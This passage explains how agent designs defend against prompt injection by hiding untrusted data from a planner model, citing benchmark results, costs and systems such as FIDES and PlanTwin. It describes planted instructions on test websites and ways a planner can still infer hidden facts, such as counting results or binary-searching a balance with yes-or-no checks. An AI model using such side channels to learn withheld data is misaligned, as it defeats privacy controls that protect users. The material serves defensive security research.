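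In browser tests, an agent with some text hidden from it had to comment on or upvote posts on simulated websites where attackers had planted instructions. It never needed the hidden text to do this. In all eight comparisons, covering four models and two websites, it completed at least as many tasks as an ordinary agent. With o3-mini on the imitation of Reddit, it completed 58.3 per cent of tasks and the ordinary agent 25.0 per cent, because the planted instructions often confused an agent that could read them.

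Withholding data also makes an agent slower and more expensive. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that, with GPT-4o, FIDES cost 1.5 to 3.3 US cents per AgentDojo task, depending on the setting, which was 1.6 to 4.3 times the cost of an agent that used labels but hid nothing. Their own planner cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents. They had not tried to reduce these costs.

A planner that reads untrusted text even once may also remain restricted for the rest of the task. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that confines this reading to a separate branch of the agent's work so that the main branch can continue. The system completed 64.2 to 91 per cent of tasks in the reported tests.

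### What the planner can still work out

With GPT-4o, the planner that could not open variables completed 43 per cent of the travel tasks, although none of them could be done by passing variables alone. Costa and colleagues attribute such results partly to flaws in the scoring and to tasks in which the right response was to do nothing. The planner also guessed. In one banking task, it had to find the price of a New Year's gift without seeing what any payment was for, so it gave the amount of the only payment dated 1 January.

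The number of results can also reveal a hidden fact. In another example, a user asks the planner to add Alice to the chat channel with the fewest messages. The software hides the channels' names and the messages, but it creates separate variables for each message, so the planner can count them. One channel returns an empty list, and the planner adds Alice to that channel without reading its name.

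Costa and colleagues give these as individual examples and do not measure how often a planner can infer hidden facts. Several other leaks are also supported by argument rather than measurement. For example, a planner with a tool for reordering insulin can guess, before using the tool, that somebody in the household has diabetes. A search that takes longer than usual probably went through more records.

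The success or failure of a call reveals at most one bit, but a planner can make many calls. Suppose a tool checks whether an account can cover a given payment, and the hidden balance is a whole number of pounds below £1,048,576. The planner can find the exact balance in 20 checks by halving the range each time. It could do the same by asking the quarantined model yes-or-no questions, so a designer has to limit the total number of answers as well as the length of each.

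Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PlanTwin*, apply a cumulative limit of this kind. Software on the user's computer replaces files and other private data with a graph of general types and relationships, and a cloud planner works only from the graph. A disclosure budget limits how much the planner can learn about each object. In tests on 60 tasks, no sensitive item reached the planner, and usefulness fell by less than 2.2 per cent. The planner might still infer the type of project or how an organisation works from the shape of the graph, and Yu and colleagues do not assume they can eliminate this risk.

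Hiding data from the planner does not hide it from the quarantined model. *SPA* (2026), a system with a similar design, instructs its quarantined model to work out implicit connections in whatever text it receives. A designer who wants to keep a fact from every language model has to use ordinary software for the step that uses it, which is easy for comparing two numbers but much harder for summarising a letter.

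### Tasks that permit strong withholding

How much a planner must be told depends on how many different responses the task may require, and the amount of data can be misleading. A pump may produce a million sensor readings a day, but if ordinary software can identify the pump's mode, the planner needs only 2 bits to respond correctly.

| Task | What the planner must learn from the data |
|---|---|
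| Forward three e-mails | Nothing |
| Send a summary that another model writes | Nothing |
| Book a hotel if its rating is above 4 | One yes-or-no answer |
| Respond to the pump | 2 bits |
| Carry out ten jobs listed in a file | At least 30 bits, if each job is equally likely to need any of eight tools |
| Review a paper | Most of the paper |

In the first four tasks, a designer can withhold a lot from the planner, provided that the counts, timings and error messages do not reveal it. This is not possible for the ten jobs or the review, because the planner needs too much information about the file or the paper. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) lists reviewing a paper and ranking products as tasks that require the agent to read untrusted data. A designer could have the quarantined model write the review, but that model would then have all the information the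 planner would have had.

Even one bit is too much to tell a planner if that bit is the secret, as it is for the planner that decides whether to send a maintenance crew to the factory. Neither hidden variables nor a different unit of privacy can change that. The designer can keep more hidden when several facts call for the same action. For example, a cleaning robot that must not wake anyone could be told to stay out of room 3, which might also mean that the floor is wet or that somebody is repairing the window. If half of such instructions are given because someone is asleep, the robot can act correctly every time and still infer only a 50% chance that someone is asleep in the room, provided it has no other evidence, such as the sound of snoring.
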